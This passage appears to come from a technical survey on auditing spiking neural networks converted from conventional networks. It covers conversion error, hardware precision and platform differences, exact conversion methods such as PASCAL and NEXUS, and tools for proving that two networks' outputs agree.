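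Running for longer than L timesteps reduces unevenness error, but it doesn't make the converted network equal to the quantized source network. As T grows, a spiking neuron's output approaches z, cut off at 0 and θ, while the source unit still rounds z to the nearest level. The difference can stay as large as θ/(2L), or 0.125 with four levels, however long the run. At 64 timesteps, the four-level VGG-16 network scored 77.10%, against 76.28% for its source network. The two networks must therefore disagree on at least 82 of the 10,000 test images, which the converted network got right and the source network got wrong.

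Without the half-step shift, long runs reduce accuracy. Bu and colleagues' four-level network without the shift reached 65.38% at 32 timesteps but fell to 49.41% at 512 or more. This is probably because rounding down makes the source network's activations about half a level too low on average, and training adapts the weights to this. In a long run, the spiking neurons lose less to rounding, so each layer receives larger inputs than its weights were trained for.

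Ramesh and Srinivasan report that on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, networks trained with four or eight levels needed about 1,024 timesteps to match their source networks. Bu and colleagues' figures support this only in part. On CIFAR-100, all three of their networks overtook their source networks within 16 to 64 timesteps. On ImageNet, VGG-16 reached 74.22% at 256 timesteps and 74.32% at 1,024 or more, against 74.29% for its source network, but it had 16 levels, not four or eight. ResNet-34, with eight levels, was still 0.93 points short at 1,024 or more. The ImageNet VGG-16 network scored only 50.97% at 16 timesteps, even though T = L there and the theorem therefore gives an estimated error of zero.

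### Changing T or stopping early

The same weights define a different function for each T, so an audit result stops applying if an operator lowers T to save battery power or raises it after moving to a faster chip. In the first table, an input of 0.8 gives an output of 1 at T = 2 and 0.75 at T = 4. A controller's output range can widen as T increases, so a larger T isn't necessarily safer.

Some systems choose T separately for each input by reading the network's output after every timestep and stopping once its confidence is high enough, so easy images take fewer timesteps than hard ones. Ramesh and Srinivasan compare their method with one of these systems, SEENN, by Li and colleagues. SEENN averaged 2.01 timesteps on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network and scored 95.08%. On ImageNet, with the larger ResNet-34, it averaged 29.53 timesteps and scored 71.84%.

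Early stopping makes the audit harder. If a network may stop after any of its first eight timesteps, the deployed system switches between eight functions, and a proof about the eighth covers only the inputs that run for all eight timesteps. The stopping rule can also make the output change abruptly, because two nearly identical inputs may stop at different timesteps. The safest course is to prove the property at every timestep where the network is allowed to stop, so that the result holds under any stopping rule. For a classifier, this means showing that the network outputs the same class at each of those timesteps for every input in the region.

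The number of timesteps can also differ from layer to layer. Where a few levels hold most of a layer's activations, Ramesh and Srinivasan reduce L for that layer and retrain the source network. Each layer then runs for as many timesteps as it has levels. A ResNet-18 network with one or four levels per layer, 2.41 on average, scored 95.34% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.51% with eight levels in every layer. On ImageNet, a VGG-16 network averaging 7.73 levels scored 71.19%, compared with 74.22% with 16. For such a network, the audit has to record a value of T for each layer, and the retrained weights need a separate audit.

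### Why coordinates suffer more than labels

A small error in the scores usually leaves a class label unchanged, because the label depends only on which score is highest, whereas any error in a predicted coordinate is an error in the output.

*Ultra-Low-Latency Spiking Neural Networks* explains the problem with YOLO, a widely used object detector. YOLO calculates the width of a box by multiplying a preset width by the exponential of a network output. Suppose the preset width is 100 pixels and the output is the rate of a single spiking neuron. At T = 4, the width can only be about 100, 128, 165, 212 or 272 pixels, so the closest boxes for an object 190 pixels wide are 22 pixels too wide and 25 too narrow. At T = 8, the largest gap between neighbouring widths shrinks from 60 pixels to 32. A real output layer combines many rates and so has finer steps, but the exponential still magnifies errors,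 and an output that is 0.125 too high makes the box 13% too wide.

The same paper measured the effect of the number of levels in the source network before conversion. On two object-detection and two lane-detection datasets, accuracy was clearly lower with fewer than eight levels and approached that of the ordinary network only above 32. Deeper networks needed more levels than shallow ones.

After conversion, the losses were far greater. The paper applied Bu and colleagues' method to lane detection on CULane, a dataset of road scenes. With a ResNet-34 network, the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of lanes found, was 7.79% at 128 timesteps and 48.35% at 256. At 128 timesteps, 83.83% of the lanes the network reported were correct, but it found only 4.09% of the lanes in the images. Misplaced lanes would have lowered the first figure, so the network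 must mostly have failed to report lanes, and coarse coordinates can't be the whole explanation. An audit that counted only false detections would have overlooked these missing lanes.

Yang and colleagues' results distinguish errors in position from errors in recognition more clearly. Their network finds actions in long videos and marks where each begins and ends. In a version that used plain integrate-and-fire neurons throughout, cutting T from 16 to 2 lowered the score from 78.7 to 58.1 (26%) when detections had to overlap the true interval by at least 30%, and from 40.6 to 22.7 (44%) when they had to overlap it by at least 70%. A wrong label lowers both scores, so the larger loss under the stricter rule suggests that boundaries were misplaced. A controller's command is more like a boundary than a label, so good classification results at a small T are weak evidence that a controller will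 stay in its safe range.

### Low-precision numbers on the chip

Everything so far assumes that the chip stores each weight and membrane potential exactly. Pedersen, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuromorphic intermediate representation*, ran the same spiking networks on seven software simulators and four digital chips, using a common format to describe each network. Pedersen and colleagues give these details of the chips:

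| Chip | Weights | Membrane potential | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Loihi 2 | 8 bits | 24 bits | Simulator matches the chip bit for bit |
| SpiNNaker2 | 8 bits | 32-bit floating point | Not fully deterministic |
| SynSense Speck | 8 bits | 16 bits | Not fully deterministic |
| SynSense Xylo Audio 2 | 8 bits | 16 bits | Bit-accurate simulator available |

The 2024 experiments used these settings. Loihi 2 is programmable and supports other precisions, so an auditor needs the settings of the actual deployment.

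If a layer's largest weight is 1, signed 8-bit storage places the possible weights about 0.008 apart, and rounding changes each weight by up to 0.004. For a neuron with 500 inputs that all spike at once, the combined error is typically about 0.05 if the rounding errors are independent. In the worst case it is about 2, which is twice a threshold of 1. More timesteps don't reduce this error, because the chip uses the same rounded weights at every step. The engineer can remove this difference between the two networks by rounding the weights before the audit, so that the auditor examines the source network with the rounded weights.

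The membrane potential needs enough range as well as precision. If a chip stores a weight of 1 as the integer 127 and the threshold is also 1, a 16-bit potential can reach about 258 times the threshold in either direction. A neuron with 1,000 inputs and weights of 0.5 could receive 500 times the threshold in one timestep. If the chip caps the potential at its limit, it discards the excess, and the layer identity fails because the potential no longer includes all the input. The auditor can rule this out by calculating the largest possible potential from the weights and T.

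Leak causes a different kind of error, because many neuromorphic neurons lose part of their potential at every timestep, whereas conversion normally assumes that they keep all of it. If the earlier neuron, with a threshold of 1 and a constant input of 0.4, loses 10% of its potential after each timestep, it spikes three times in ten timesteps instead of four. With an input of 0.09, its potential levels off at 0.9 and it never spikes. Pedersen and colleagues could not run their converted network on Xylo, partly because that chip has no integrate-and-fire neurons without leak.

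### The same network on different platforms

For one of their tests, Pedersen and colleagues trained a ReLU network to recognise handwritten digits recorded by an event camera, a sensor that reports changes in brightness, and converted it to a spiking network with a simulator called Sinabs. The converted network scored 98.5% in Sinabs, between 97.1% and 98.1% in four other simulators, and 98.2% on both Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2. On Speck, the chip Sinabs is designed for, it scored 95.4%, so the error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.6%. The experiment does not separate the effect of Speck's low precision from that of its irregular timing. Firing rates in the first layer also differed between some platforms with similar accuracy.

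A second network, which read Braille letters, had feedback connections, so its earlier spikes influenced later ones. Pedersen and colleagues trained it directly as a spiking network in the snnTorch simulator. With a hard reset, it scored 95.0% in snnTorch, 85.0% on SpiNNaker2, 55.7% in the Nengo simulator and 48.6% on Loihi 2. With a soft reset, it scored 92.1% in snnTorch and 71.4% in the Rockpool simulator. Pedersen and colleagues explain that feedback magnifies small differences between platforms. Such differences could also grow in a converted controller whose commands affect its next input.

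Low precision can't explain the disagreement between simulators. Pedersen and colleagues also point to differences in the neuron models, such as when a neuron resets and whether it applies the leak before or after checking the threshold. Loihi 2 checks the threshold before adding the current input, so every spike comes one timestep late. The delay hardly matters in a long run like the digit test, whose recordings lasted about 300 timesteps. But in a network with ten spiking layers, the delays add up to ten timesteps, so a four-timestep run would end before any spike could reach the output. The engineer has to extend the run, and the auditor has to model the chip's order of operations.

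On chips without a common clock, spikes from the same timestep may arrive in any order. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1 receives inputs of 2 and −2 in one timestep. A simulator adds them, gets zero and produces no spike. An event-driven neuron checks its threshold after each arrival, so it spikes if the positive input comes first. Analog chips add noise and small differences between circuits, which Pedersen and colleagues did not measure.

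An auditor can test a network for Loihi 2 or Xylo in a simulator that reproduces the chip's arithmetic exactly, and a proof about that arithmetic would apply to the chip. For Speck and SpiNNaker2, as with random shuffling, a proof has to cover every order in which the hardware allows spikes to arrive, and repeated tests can only estimate how often the output changes.

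## Conversions built to be exact

Unevenness error arises because a spiking neuron can fire before all its input has arrived. Designers of exact conversions avoid this error by making neurons wait, letting them cancel spikes, or completing the calculation in one timestep. Their theorems do not all compare the same two networks, so an auditor needs to know which network the converted one equals, and for which inputs.

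### One spike per neuron

Stanojevic, Woźniak and colleagues (2022), in *An Exact Mapping from ReLU Networks to Spiking Neural Networks*, convert an ordinary ReLU network into one whose neurons each spike once. The timing of the spike carries the value. Each layer has a time window, which opens at t_min, when the previous layer's window closes, and itself closes at t_max. A neuron with activation x spikes at

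t = t_max − x

so larger activations produce earlier spikes. A neuron that has not spiked by t_max receives a pulse that forces it to, and this late spike represents zero.

The engineer first rescales the source network so that the weights into each neuron add up to less than 1. This leaves the network's output unchanged, because a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias can shrink by any factor if its outgoing weights grow by the same factor. The spiking network then uses the weights

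J = α·w / (1 − sum of the neuron's incoming weights)

Here α is a constant input that makes the potential rise steadily, and each arriving spike changes the speed of that rise by J. Once all the spikes have arrived, the speed is positive and constant, so the potential crosses the threshold only once. A very high threshold keeps the neuron silent until the window opens.

In the earlier example, a neuron receives activations of 0.6 and 0.4 through weights of 2 and −2. The weights add up to zero, so with α = 1 they stay the same. If the input window runs from 0 to 1, the two spikes arrive at 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose the neuron's own window runs from 1 to 2.5, which gives a threshold of 2.5. Its potential is 1.4 when the window opens, rises by 1 per unit of time and reaches the threshold at 2.1. That is 0.4 before the window closes, matching the ReLU unit's output.

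The equality holds only if every activation fits in its window. Stanojevic and colleagues make each window 1.5 times as long as the layer's largest activation on the training data, or on a representative sample of it. In the example, inputs of 1 and 0 would give a ReLU output of 2, but the earliest spike in the window represents only 1.5. An unusual or malicious input could therefore break the equality. The engineer can rule this out by calculating the largest possible activation from the weights and the input range, then lengthening the window to match. The network then takes longer to run.

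In simulation, the converted networks chose the same class as their source networks for every test image, including those from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365, a large collection of scene photographs. Matching classes don't establish that the scores were equal. The simulations also kept the threshold constant instead of raising it before the window opened. The proof covers this shortcut only for a sufficiently large α, and the simulations used α = 1.

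### What a clock does to spike times

The mapping assumes that a spike can occur at any instant. A chip that works in timesteps has to round spike times, which brings back quantization error. Lenz, Orchard and Sheik (2023), in *Ultra-low-power Image Classification on Neuromorphic Hardware*, measured the effect with a similar spike-time code called Quartz. On CIFAR-10, converting a VGG-11 network raised its error rate from 7.61% to 7.62% with 64 timesteps per layer and to 7.77% with 32. The error rate of a deeper network, MobileNet-V1, rose from 11.41% to 13.40%. On ImageNet, the error rate of a VGG-11 network rose from 31.89% to 32.66%.

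These runs are long because the layers operate one after another. With 64 timesteps per layer, VGG-11 needs 514 in total. For a fixed number of timesteps, increasing a layer's range also makes its resolution coarser. With 64 timesteps, lengthening the layer's window from 1.5 to 2 increases the spacing between values from 0.023 to 0.031. For a clocked chip, an audit of the ReLU network must therefore bound the rounding error as well as the activations.

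Imperfect hardware causes further errors. When Stanojevic and colleagues shifted spike times at random, with a standard deviation of 0.01, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.59% to 92.93%. Varying α from neuron to neuron with a standard deviation of only 0.001 lowered accuracy sharply, because the error in the potential builds up for as long as the neuron collects input.

Stanojevic, Woźniak and colleagues later trained the converted network further so that it tolerates noise and low-precision weights (*High-performance deep spiking neural networks with 0.3 spikes per neuron*, 2024). This changes the weights, so an audit of the original network no longer applies. However, the mapping also works in reverse, so the engineer can use the new weights and thresholds to calculate a ReLU network with the same outputs for the auditor to examine.

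### PASCAL: correct the count, then send it

PASCAL, the method of Ramesh and Srinivasan, starts from a quantized source network with the staircase activation described earlier. If a layer has L levels and a largest output of θ, each spike represents θ/L, which is also the threshold. The potential starts at half the threshold. Each neuron then works in three stages:

1. **Integrate.** The neuron receives its input, spikes in the usual way and counts its spikes, but does not send them on.
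2. **Correct.** With no new input, the neuron adds a spike to the count whenever its potential is at or above the threshold. Whenever the potential is negative, it removes a spike and adds the threshold back.
3. **Re-emit.** The neuron sends the corrected number of spikes to the next layer, one per timestep, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of L.

The table applies this to the arrival-order example with L = 5 and θ = 1. Potentials are in multiples of the threshold, so they start at 0.5.

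| | Alternating | Positive input first | Negative input first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted input | 2, −2, 2, −2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, −2, −2 | −2, −2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Count after integration | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Potential after integration | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correction | none | remove 2 | add 1 |
| Corrected count | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Timesteps with an output spike | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Value sent on | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

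All three orders now give the correct value and the same output spikes, so the order in this layer cannot change the pattern the next layer receives.

If neighbouring layers have the same number of levels, the correction stage has a fixed length of L − 1 timesteps. This is always enough to correct the spike count. If the neuron spiked in the last integration timestep, its count is at least 1, and L − 1 more spikes would bring it to the maximum. If it did not, its count is at most L − 1, and removing L − 1 spikes would bring it to zero.

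Ramesh and Srinivasan prove that the converted network assigns the same class probabilities as the quantized source network for every input. The proof goes layer by layer. If a layer's spikes add up to the source activation, the next layer's weighted sums match those in the source network, and the three stages then reproduce the staircase. The first layer computes its activation conventionally, then turns it into spikes.

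An auditor should check how the last layer's scores are computed and normalized. The proof averages them over L timesteps, which makes them L times smaller than the source network's. It then divides each score by their total, which cancels the factor of L. Softmax would not cancel it. With L = 4, source scores of 4 and 0 give the first class a softmax probability of 98%, but the averaged scores of 1 and 0 give 73%. The chosen class is the same, but a rule that acts only above 90% confidence would act for the source network and not for the converted one. Summing the scores over the timesteps instead of averaging them avoids this mismatch.

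The accuracies Ramesh and Srinivasan measured also differ slightly between the conventional and spiking networks. A VGG-16 network with four levels scored 76.28% on CIFAR-100 before conversion and 76.06% after, so the two versions disagreed on at least 22 of the 10,000 test images. On ImageNet, a ResNet-34 network gained 0.13 points after conversion. Ramesh and Srinivasan attribute the differences to floating-point imprecision. The spiking network adds up its input in a different order, and a difference in the last digit can push an input across the boundary between two levels. The theorem therefore applies to exact arithmetic, and the software behind these results computed a slightly different function.

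The correction also takes time, because each neuron needs 3L − 1 timesteps for L levels, or 11 for four. Ramesh and Srinivasan report T = 4 because they count only the timesteps in which spikes pass to the next layer. The controller in the earlier example had time for only six timesteps, so it could not finish even one such layer. The correction adds little computation, about 1.5% of the preceding layer's work in a typical case with eight levels.

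### Whole numbers and single elements

Whole-number arithmetic removes the rounding problem, because the order of addition no longer matters. *NeuroFlex* (Manjunath, Ramesh and Srinivasan, 2026) uses it to extend PASCAL's equality to individual output elements. The proposed accelerator can compute one element of a layer conventionally and its neighbour with spikes, and each element has the same value either way.

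In their example, θ is 12, L is 3 and the inputs are 7, 0 and −4. Each spike represents 4 and the potential starts at 2. The neuron spikes at the first two timesteps and ends with a potential of −3, so it removes one spike and outputs 4. The conventional calculation adds the inputs to get 3 and rounds to the nearest multiple of 4, also giving 4.

The starting potential, θ/(2L), must be a whole number, and θ must fit in eight bits. If the layer uses batch normalization, a rescaling step between layers, its scaling factor must be a whole number, and so must its bias and offsets after they are divided by L. A trained network will rarely meet these conditions without rounding. The registers must also be wide enough to hold the largest possible sums. The design uses 11 bits for the weighted spike inputs and 14 for the membrane potential.

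Manjunath and colleagues list results for image classifiers and for language models such as GPT-2 XL. They report one accuracy figure per model and rely on the proof to apply it to both modes, so the figures don't separately test whether the two modes are equal. The proof covers weighted sums, batch normalization and the staircase activation, but softmax and layer normalization in a transformer need a separate argument.

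### Equality whatever the order of arrival

PASCAL relies on a schedule that tells each neuron when its input is complete. Chips without a common clock may have no such schedule. Yan, You and colleagues (2026), in *Determinism in the Undetermined*, prove a more general result for them, which rests on three requirements:

- Every unit of input either leaves the neuron through a spike or stays in its potential.
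- For each total input, only one spike count lets the neuron come to rest.
- Each spike brings the neuron closer to rest by at least a fixed amount.

In the arrival-order example, the starting potential and the input add up to 2.5 thresholds. If a neuron rests only when its potential is between zero and one threshold, it must end with two spikes and a remaining potential of 0.5 thresholds, regardless of the order in which the input arrives. Yan and colleagues prove that in a network of such neurons without loops, the final output depends only on the total input, even if spikes suffer random delays. They also show that these spiking networks and quantized conventional networks correspond exactly, in both directions.

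This theorem covers every order of arrival, so an auditor of an asynchronous chip doesn't have to check each order separately. But leaky neurons violate the first requirement, as do neurons whose potential hits the limit of its register. Loops can also make the result depend on timing again. The theorem sets no general limit on how many spikes the network needs before it comes to rest, so a controller that reads its output at a fixed deadline might read it before all the corrections have arrived.

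### Several thresholds in a single timestep

*One-Timestep is Enough* replaces repeated timesteps with a neuron that can send several spikes at once. Its output is

output = θ_M · clip(⌊h/θ_M⌋, 0, N)

where h is the potential, θ_M is the spacing between thresholds and N is the largest number of spikes. With θ_M = θ/T and N = T, this neuron has the same possible outputs as an integrate-and-fire neuron that runs for T timesteps. For the constant input of 0.4 used earlier, with a threshold of 1 and T = 4, both output 0.25.

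The paper proves that the two neurons give equal outputs if the starting potential and the input at every timestep lie between zero and θ. A second theorem extends this to whole networks if every operation outside the neurons is linear. Both theorems compare two spiking networks and don't establish how closely either one matches the source network.

Real networks often break these conditions because weights can be negative and inputs can exceed the threshold. In the arrival-order example, the ordinary integrate-and-fire neuron's output depends on the order, but a single-timestep neuron with thresholds 0.2 apart receives the average input and always outputs 0.4. The single-timestep neuron is more accurate, but the two are not equivalent. For such inputs, the paper uses paired neurons that handle positive and negative parts separately, and proves only that the outputs differ by at most (C_v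 + C_θ)/T, where C_v depends on the residual potentials and C_θ on the thresholds. An auditor would need numerical limits on both constants to use this bound.

The neuron that the paper tests departs further from the theorems. It places its thresholds close together where activations are common and far apart where they are rare, and a search for the best validation accuracy sets the overall scale. In the version for transformers, the published formula with M = 4 allows positive outputs of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11 and 19 units. The neuron moves up to 19 only when its input reaches 18.5, so it represents an input of 18.4 as 11. Errors this large may rarely affect accuracy, and the paper reports 88.8% on ImageNet, but a worst-case proof has to account for them.

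A simpler way to get an exact result is to use only one timestep, which makes the neuron's response a fixed staircase function. The auditor can use this function in the source network in place of the spiking neurons and examine the resulting conventional network, which computes the same function as the spiking network up to rounding. This approach requires a chip that can compare each potential with many thresholds and send several spikes at once.

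### NEXUS: arithmetic from spiking logic gates

*NEXUS* (Tang, 2026) uses spiking neurons as logic gates. A neuron with a threshold of 1.5 and two inputs of weight 1 spikes only if both inputs do, which makes it an AND gate. With a threshold of 0.5, it is an OR gate. Tang combines these gates into circuits that follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Each 32-bit number is represented by 32 parallel channels, with a spike for every 1. The circuits also handle softmax and normalization, so the source network doesn't need quantized activations.

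Tang describes the result as "bit-exact", but the reported measurements show small differences. These are given in units in the last place, where one unit is the gap between one floating-point number and the next. On Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, the outputs differed from those of the standard software by 6.19 units on average and 512 at most. Only 27.7% matched exactly. No absolute difference exceeded 2.24 × 10⁻⁸.

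Tang attributes these differences to the order of additions, which can change a floating-point sum. Each circuit may follow the standard exactly, but the network performs its operations in a different order from the reference software. Some functions also use different formulas. The circuit for GELU, an activation function common in transformers, computes a well-known approximation that differs from the exact function by up to about 0.02. If the source network uses the exact function, that error would be far larger than any rounding error.

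For LLaMA-2 70B, the largest model tested, Tang reports only benchmark accuracy. The scores match the source model's to two decimal places on all four benchmarks, including 65.40% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The average of 6.19 units comes from the much smaller Qwen model. Differences of this size would rarely affect a property that holds by a reasonable margin, but they can change the next word when two candidates have almost equal scores.

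The method uses about 3,348 neurons for each addition and about 4,089 for each multiplication, so a model with 70 billion weights would need roughly 500 trillion neuron operations for each token (a word or part of a word). Tang estimates that a small transformer block would use 724 nanojoules per token on Intel's Loihi chip, 58 times less than on a graphics processor, but this appears to be a unit error. The paper's 30.7 million spikes at 23.6 picojoules each come to 724 microjoules, about 17 times more than the 42 microjoules Tang reports for the graphics processor.

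#### Leak and noise

Tang also tested how well the gates tolerate imperfect hardware. Individual gates, a 4-bit adder and a 4-bit multiplier kept 100% accuracy even when neurons lost 90% of their potential per timestep. Each gate produces its output within a single timestep, before leak can affect the result.

Under the same equations, potential left over from one calculation can also cause an error in the next. If only one input of an AND gate spikes, the potential rises to 1 and the gate correctly stays silent, but the potential stays at 1 because there is no leak. If only one input spikes in the next calculation, the potential reaches 2 and the gate fires wrongly. The engineer therefore has to clear every potential between calculations.

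Noise is a greater problem. With random noise of standard deviation 0.2 on their inputs, single gates were still right about 98% of the time, but the 4-bit multiplier's accuracy fell to 75%. Noise of 0.05 reduced the accuracy of 32-bit addition to 85%. If errors were independent, a sum of 100 such additions would almost always contain at least one. Under rate coding, one lost spike changes a neuron's value by θ/T, whereas one wrong bit in the exponent of a floating-point number can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and a proof that assumes perfect gates does not rule this out.

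### Which network to audit

Spike-time coding and NEXUS aim to reproduce the original network, so an audit of that network remains relevant if the auditor also accounts for time windows and rounding. PASCAL, NeuroFlex and the theorem of Yan and colleagues establish that the spiking network equals a quantized network, so for these methods the auditor should examine the quantized network, with its final weights and after any rounding.

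An audit of the earlier ReLU network does not cover the quantization step. In the earlier controller example, the proved output range left a margin of 0.1. Quantizing to four levels with a maximum of 1 can change each activation between 0 and 1 by up to 0.125. If the absolute weights into the output add up to 2, the output can change by 0.25, which is more than the margin. An exact conversion would then reproduce any unsafe output. The training that produces the quantized network is also another point at which tampered data could introduce a backdoor.

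The auditor should record the findings together with the conditions of the equality theorem, such as the number of levels, the input range, the number format and the register widths. The theorem also makes the implementation easier to test, because in whole-number arithmetic each neuron's corrected spike count must equal its source activation, expressed in levels, for every input. A single mismatch proves that the software has a fault or that a condition does not hold, even if the two networks are equally accurate.

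## Proving that the two networks agree closely enough

Most conversions aren't exact, so the auditor needs a proof, which equivalence checking aims to provide, that the two networks differ by a small enough amount on every input in the audited region. The acceptable difference depends on the audit result, so the auditor first chooses a notion of equivalence. As before, f is the source network's function and g is the converted network's function for a fixed T.

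| Notion | Condition for every input in the region | Results that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Identical outputs | f(x) = g(x) | Any result about outputs |
| Outputs within ε | No output differs by more than ε | Results with a large enough margin |
| Same top class | The same class has the highest score | Results about predicted labels |
| Agreement on one property | g satisfies the property wherever f does | That property only |

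Closeness within ε does not guarantee a shared top class, or vice versa. If one network gives two classes scores of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51, each score differs by only 0.02, but the top class is different. Scores of 10 and 0 in one network and 1 and 0 in the other give the same top class, although the first score differs by 9. Teuber, Kern and Janzen (2025), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, found cases in their tests where the two criteria gave different answers.

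Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, point out that if network A is within ε of B, and B is within ε of C, A and C may still be more than ε apart. But A and C differ by at most the sum of the two bounds, so if quantization changes each output by at most 0.1 and conversion changes it by at most 0.2, the total change is at most 0.3. An exact conversion such as PASCAL adds no further change, so the auditor only has to bound the effect of quantization.

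### How much difference a result can tolerate

The earlier rule for classifiers was that the error in each score must be less than half the gap between the top two. To apply it to a whole region, suppose that the source network's top class, k, beats every other class, j, by at least a margin m there, and that conversion changes each score by at most ε. Then:

- g_k(x) ≥ f_k(x) − ε
- g_j(x) ≤ f_j(x) + ε

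Subtracting gives g_k(x) − g_j(x) ≥ m − 2ε. If m > 2ε, the converted network predicts the same class everywhere in the region.

A source network with scores of 2.0 and 1.1 has a margin of 0.9. If conversion changes each score by at most ε = 0.3, the converted scores are at worst 1.7 and 1.4, so the decision stays the same, with a margin of at least 0.3. If ε = 0.5, the scores could be 1.5 and 1.6, which would reverse the decision, so the proof fails.

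This rule is stricter than necessary when the errors in the two scores tend to move together. For example, if conversion raises both scores by 0.5, the gap between them stays the same. The auditor can instead add a final layer to each network that subtracts the other score from the top one, and check that the error in this difference is smaller than m. With ten classes, this takes nine subtractions.

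A ReLU network's scores change continuously with its input, so the margin falls to zero at any boundary between classes. The rule therefore can't cover a connected region that contains such a boundary. Teuber and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring agreement only where the source network is confident. If softmax gives the top class a probability of at least δ, its score must exceed every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). With ε = 0.3, the required gap of more than 0.6 is guaranteed wherever the source network's confidence is above 64.6%. With ε = 0.5, the threshold is 73.1%.

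For a controller, the conversion error must fit within the margin between the source network's output and the limits of the safe range. If the error bound is different in each direction, the auditor can check each limit separately. For example, if the safe range is −1 to 1 and the source output stays between −0.9 and 0.85, an error between −0.08 and 0.14 is acceptable because the converted output stays between −0.98 and 0.99.

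Some audits also report a Lipschitz bound, K, which means that the source network's outputs for two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most K·d. K alone doesn't bound the difference between the converted network's outputs, because a spiking neuron's output jumps by at least θ/T whenever its spike count changes, however close the two inputs are. The auditor also needs ε, which gives a bound of K·d + 2ε for the converted network.

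### Giving both networks to a solver

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Eleftheriadis and colleagues use one to compare two conventional networks as follows:

1. Create variables for the inputs and for each unit's weighted sum, z, and output, h. For a ReLU unit, require that either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0.
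2. Do the same for the other network, using the same input variables.
3. Restrict the inputs to the region of interest.
4. Add the opposite of the desired result, for instance that at least one output differs by ε or more.

If the solver shows that no values satisfy all the conditions, the networks are equivalent in the chosen sense. If it finds values that satisfy them, those values include an input on which the networks disagree. Given enough time and memory, the method can settle any such question about ReLU networks.

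Eleftheriadis and colleagues first compared networks with exact copies of themselves. The solver, Z3, confirmed equivalence for networks with up to 5.6 million parameters in less than half an hour. This was an easy case, probably because the solver could cancel matching expressions. They then compared a digit classifier with 7,960 parameters to a copy with one parameter altered. Z3 proved within 30 seconds that the outputs stayed within two loose bounds, but it could not determine within the ten-minute limit whether the top class stayed the same. With two parameters altered, it settled none of these questions in time. Conversion changes the network much more than this, because it replaces every hidden unit.

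Finding a disagreement was usually easier. For digit classifiers with different architectures, Z3 typically found one within two minutes, even with more than 700,000 variables. For three versions of a lane-keeping controller that differed only in how long they had been trained, Z3 showed in two seconds that the outputs were not identical. However, it could not establish within ten minutes whether their steering angles could differ by 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), in a range of only 60 degrees to either side.

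### Tracking the difference layer by layer

A faster approach is to calculate ranges instead of searching for exact values. The simplest version subtracts one network's output range from the other's, but this ignores that both networks receive the same input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small network. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which ranges from 0 to 2. Subtracting the ranges of two identical copies gives a possible difference of up to 2, although the copies always agree.

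A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus multiples of unknowns that the values share, each between −1 and 1. Here x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, so x₁ − x₂ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂. Weighted sums are exact in this form, and shared unknowns cancel when the auditor subtracts one network's values from the other's.

The difficulty comes from ReLU units whose input can be either positive or negative, such as the one that receives x₁ − x₂. The zonotope has to approximate its output, here as 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, where the new unknown e₃ covers the approximation error. Each copy of the network gets its own new unknown, and these don't cancel, which leaves a possible difference of up to 0.5. (Athavale and colleagues use a looser approximation in their example and get 1.)

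VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber and colleagues built, avoids this loss by carrying a separate zonotope for the difference between the networks. It starts at zero, because the inputs are equal. At each weighted sum it becomes:

new difference = W₁ × old difference + (W₁ − W₂) × values in network 2 + (b₁ − b₂)

VeryDiff tracks the difference between the two networks through each pair of corresponding ReLU units. If both units are always positive, the difference passes through unchanged, and if both are always negative, it becomes zero. If both can have either sign, VeryDiff scales the difference and adds an unknown for the error. For two identical networks, every term is zero, so the tool proves at once that they are equal. If the final difference is too large, VeryDiff splits the input region in half and repeats the analysis on each half, but it is not guaranteed to reach an answer.

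Teuber and colleagues compared networks with copies from which they had pruned some of the weights. For aircraft collision avoidance, their tool, VeryDiff, proved that the two networks' outputs were within ε of each other in 150 cases, compared with 121 for the best other tool. For digit recognition, the figures were 352 and 175. Tracking the difference between the networks increased the number of proofs about fifteenfold in the digit tests. This advantage shrinks when the weights differ more or when approximation errors build up over many ReLU units.

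Tracking the difference did not help to prove that the top class was always the same, and it slowed the tool down. Near a class boundary, the source network's top two scores can be almost equal, so a tiny difference between the networks could reverse their order. A confidence threshold excludes these cases by requiring a larger gap from the source network than from the other network, as the 2ε rule does. With such thresholds, VeryDiff produced 77 proofs for a particle classifier used at CERN, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose tool. But some guarantees were very narrow, because for three networks both tools succeeded only for inputs that the source network classified with at least 99.99999% confidence.

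### Robustness across a whole input range

In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues adapted differential zonotopes to compare one network's outputs for two nearby inputs. Their tool, TwoSafe, represents each input using an unknown that both inputs share and a smaller unknown of its own. For example, it writes two inputs between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1 as 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂ and 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃, where each e is between −1 and 1. Subtracting one from the other cancels the shared part and leaves a difference of at most 0.1.

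The tool can prove that any two nearby inputs receive the same class if the network is confident about both. Unlike most robustness proofs, this covers a large range of inputs, not only the neighbourhoods of chosen examples. Earlier methods had worked only on networks with up to 15 ReLU units. Athavale and colleagues verified an activity-recognition network with 561 inputs and 500 ReLU units in 11 seconds, for a confidence threshold of 60% and changes of up to 0.001 in each input. A deeper collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLU units took almost two hours at the same threshold, but only 146 seconds at 99%.

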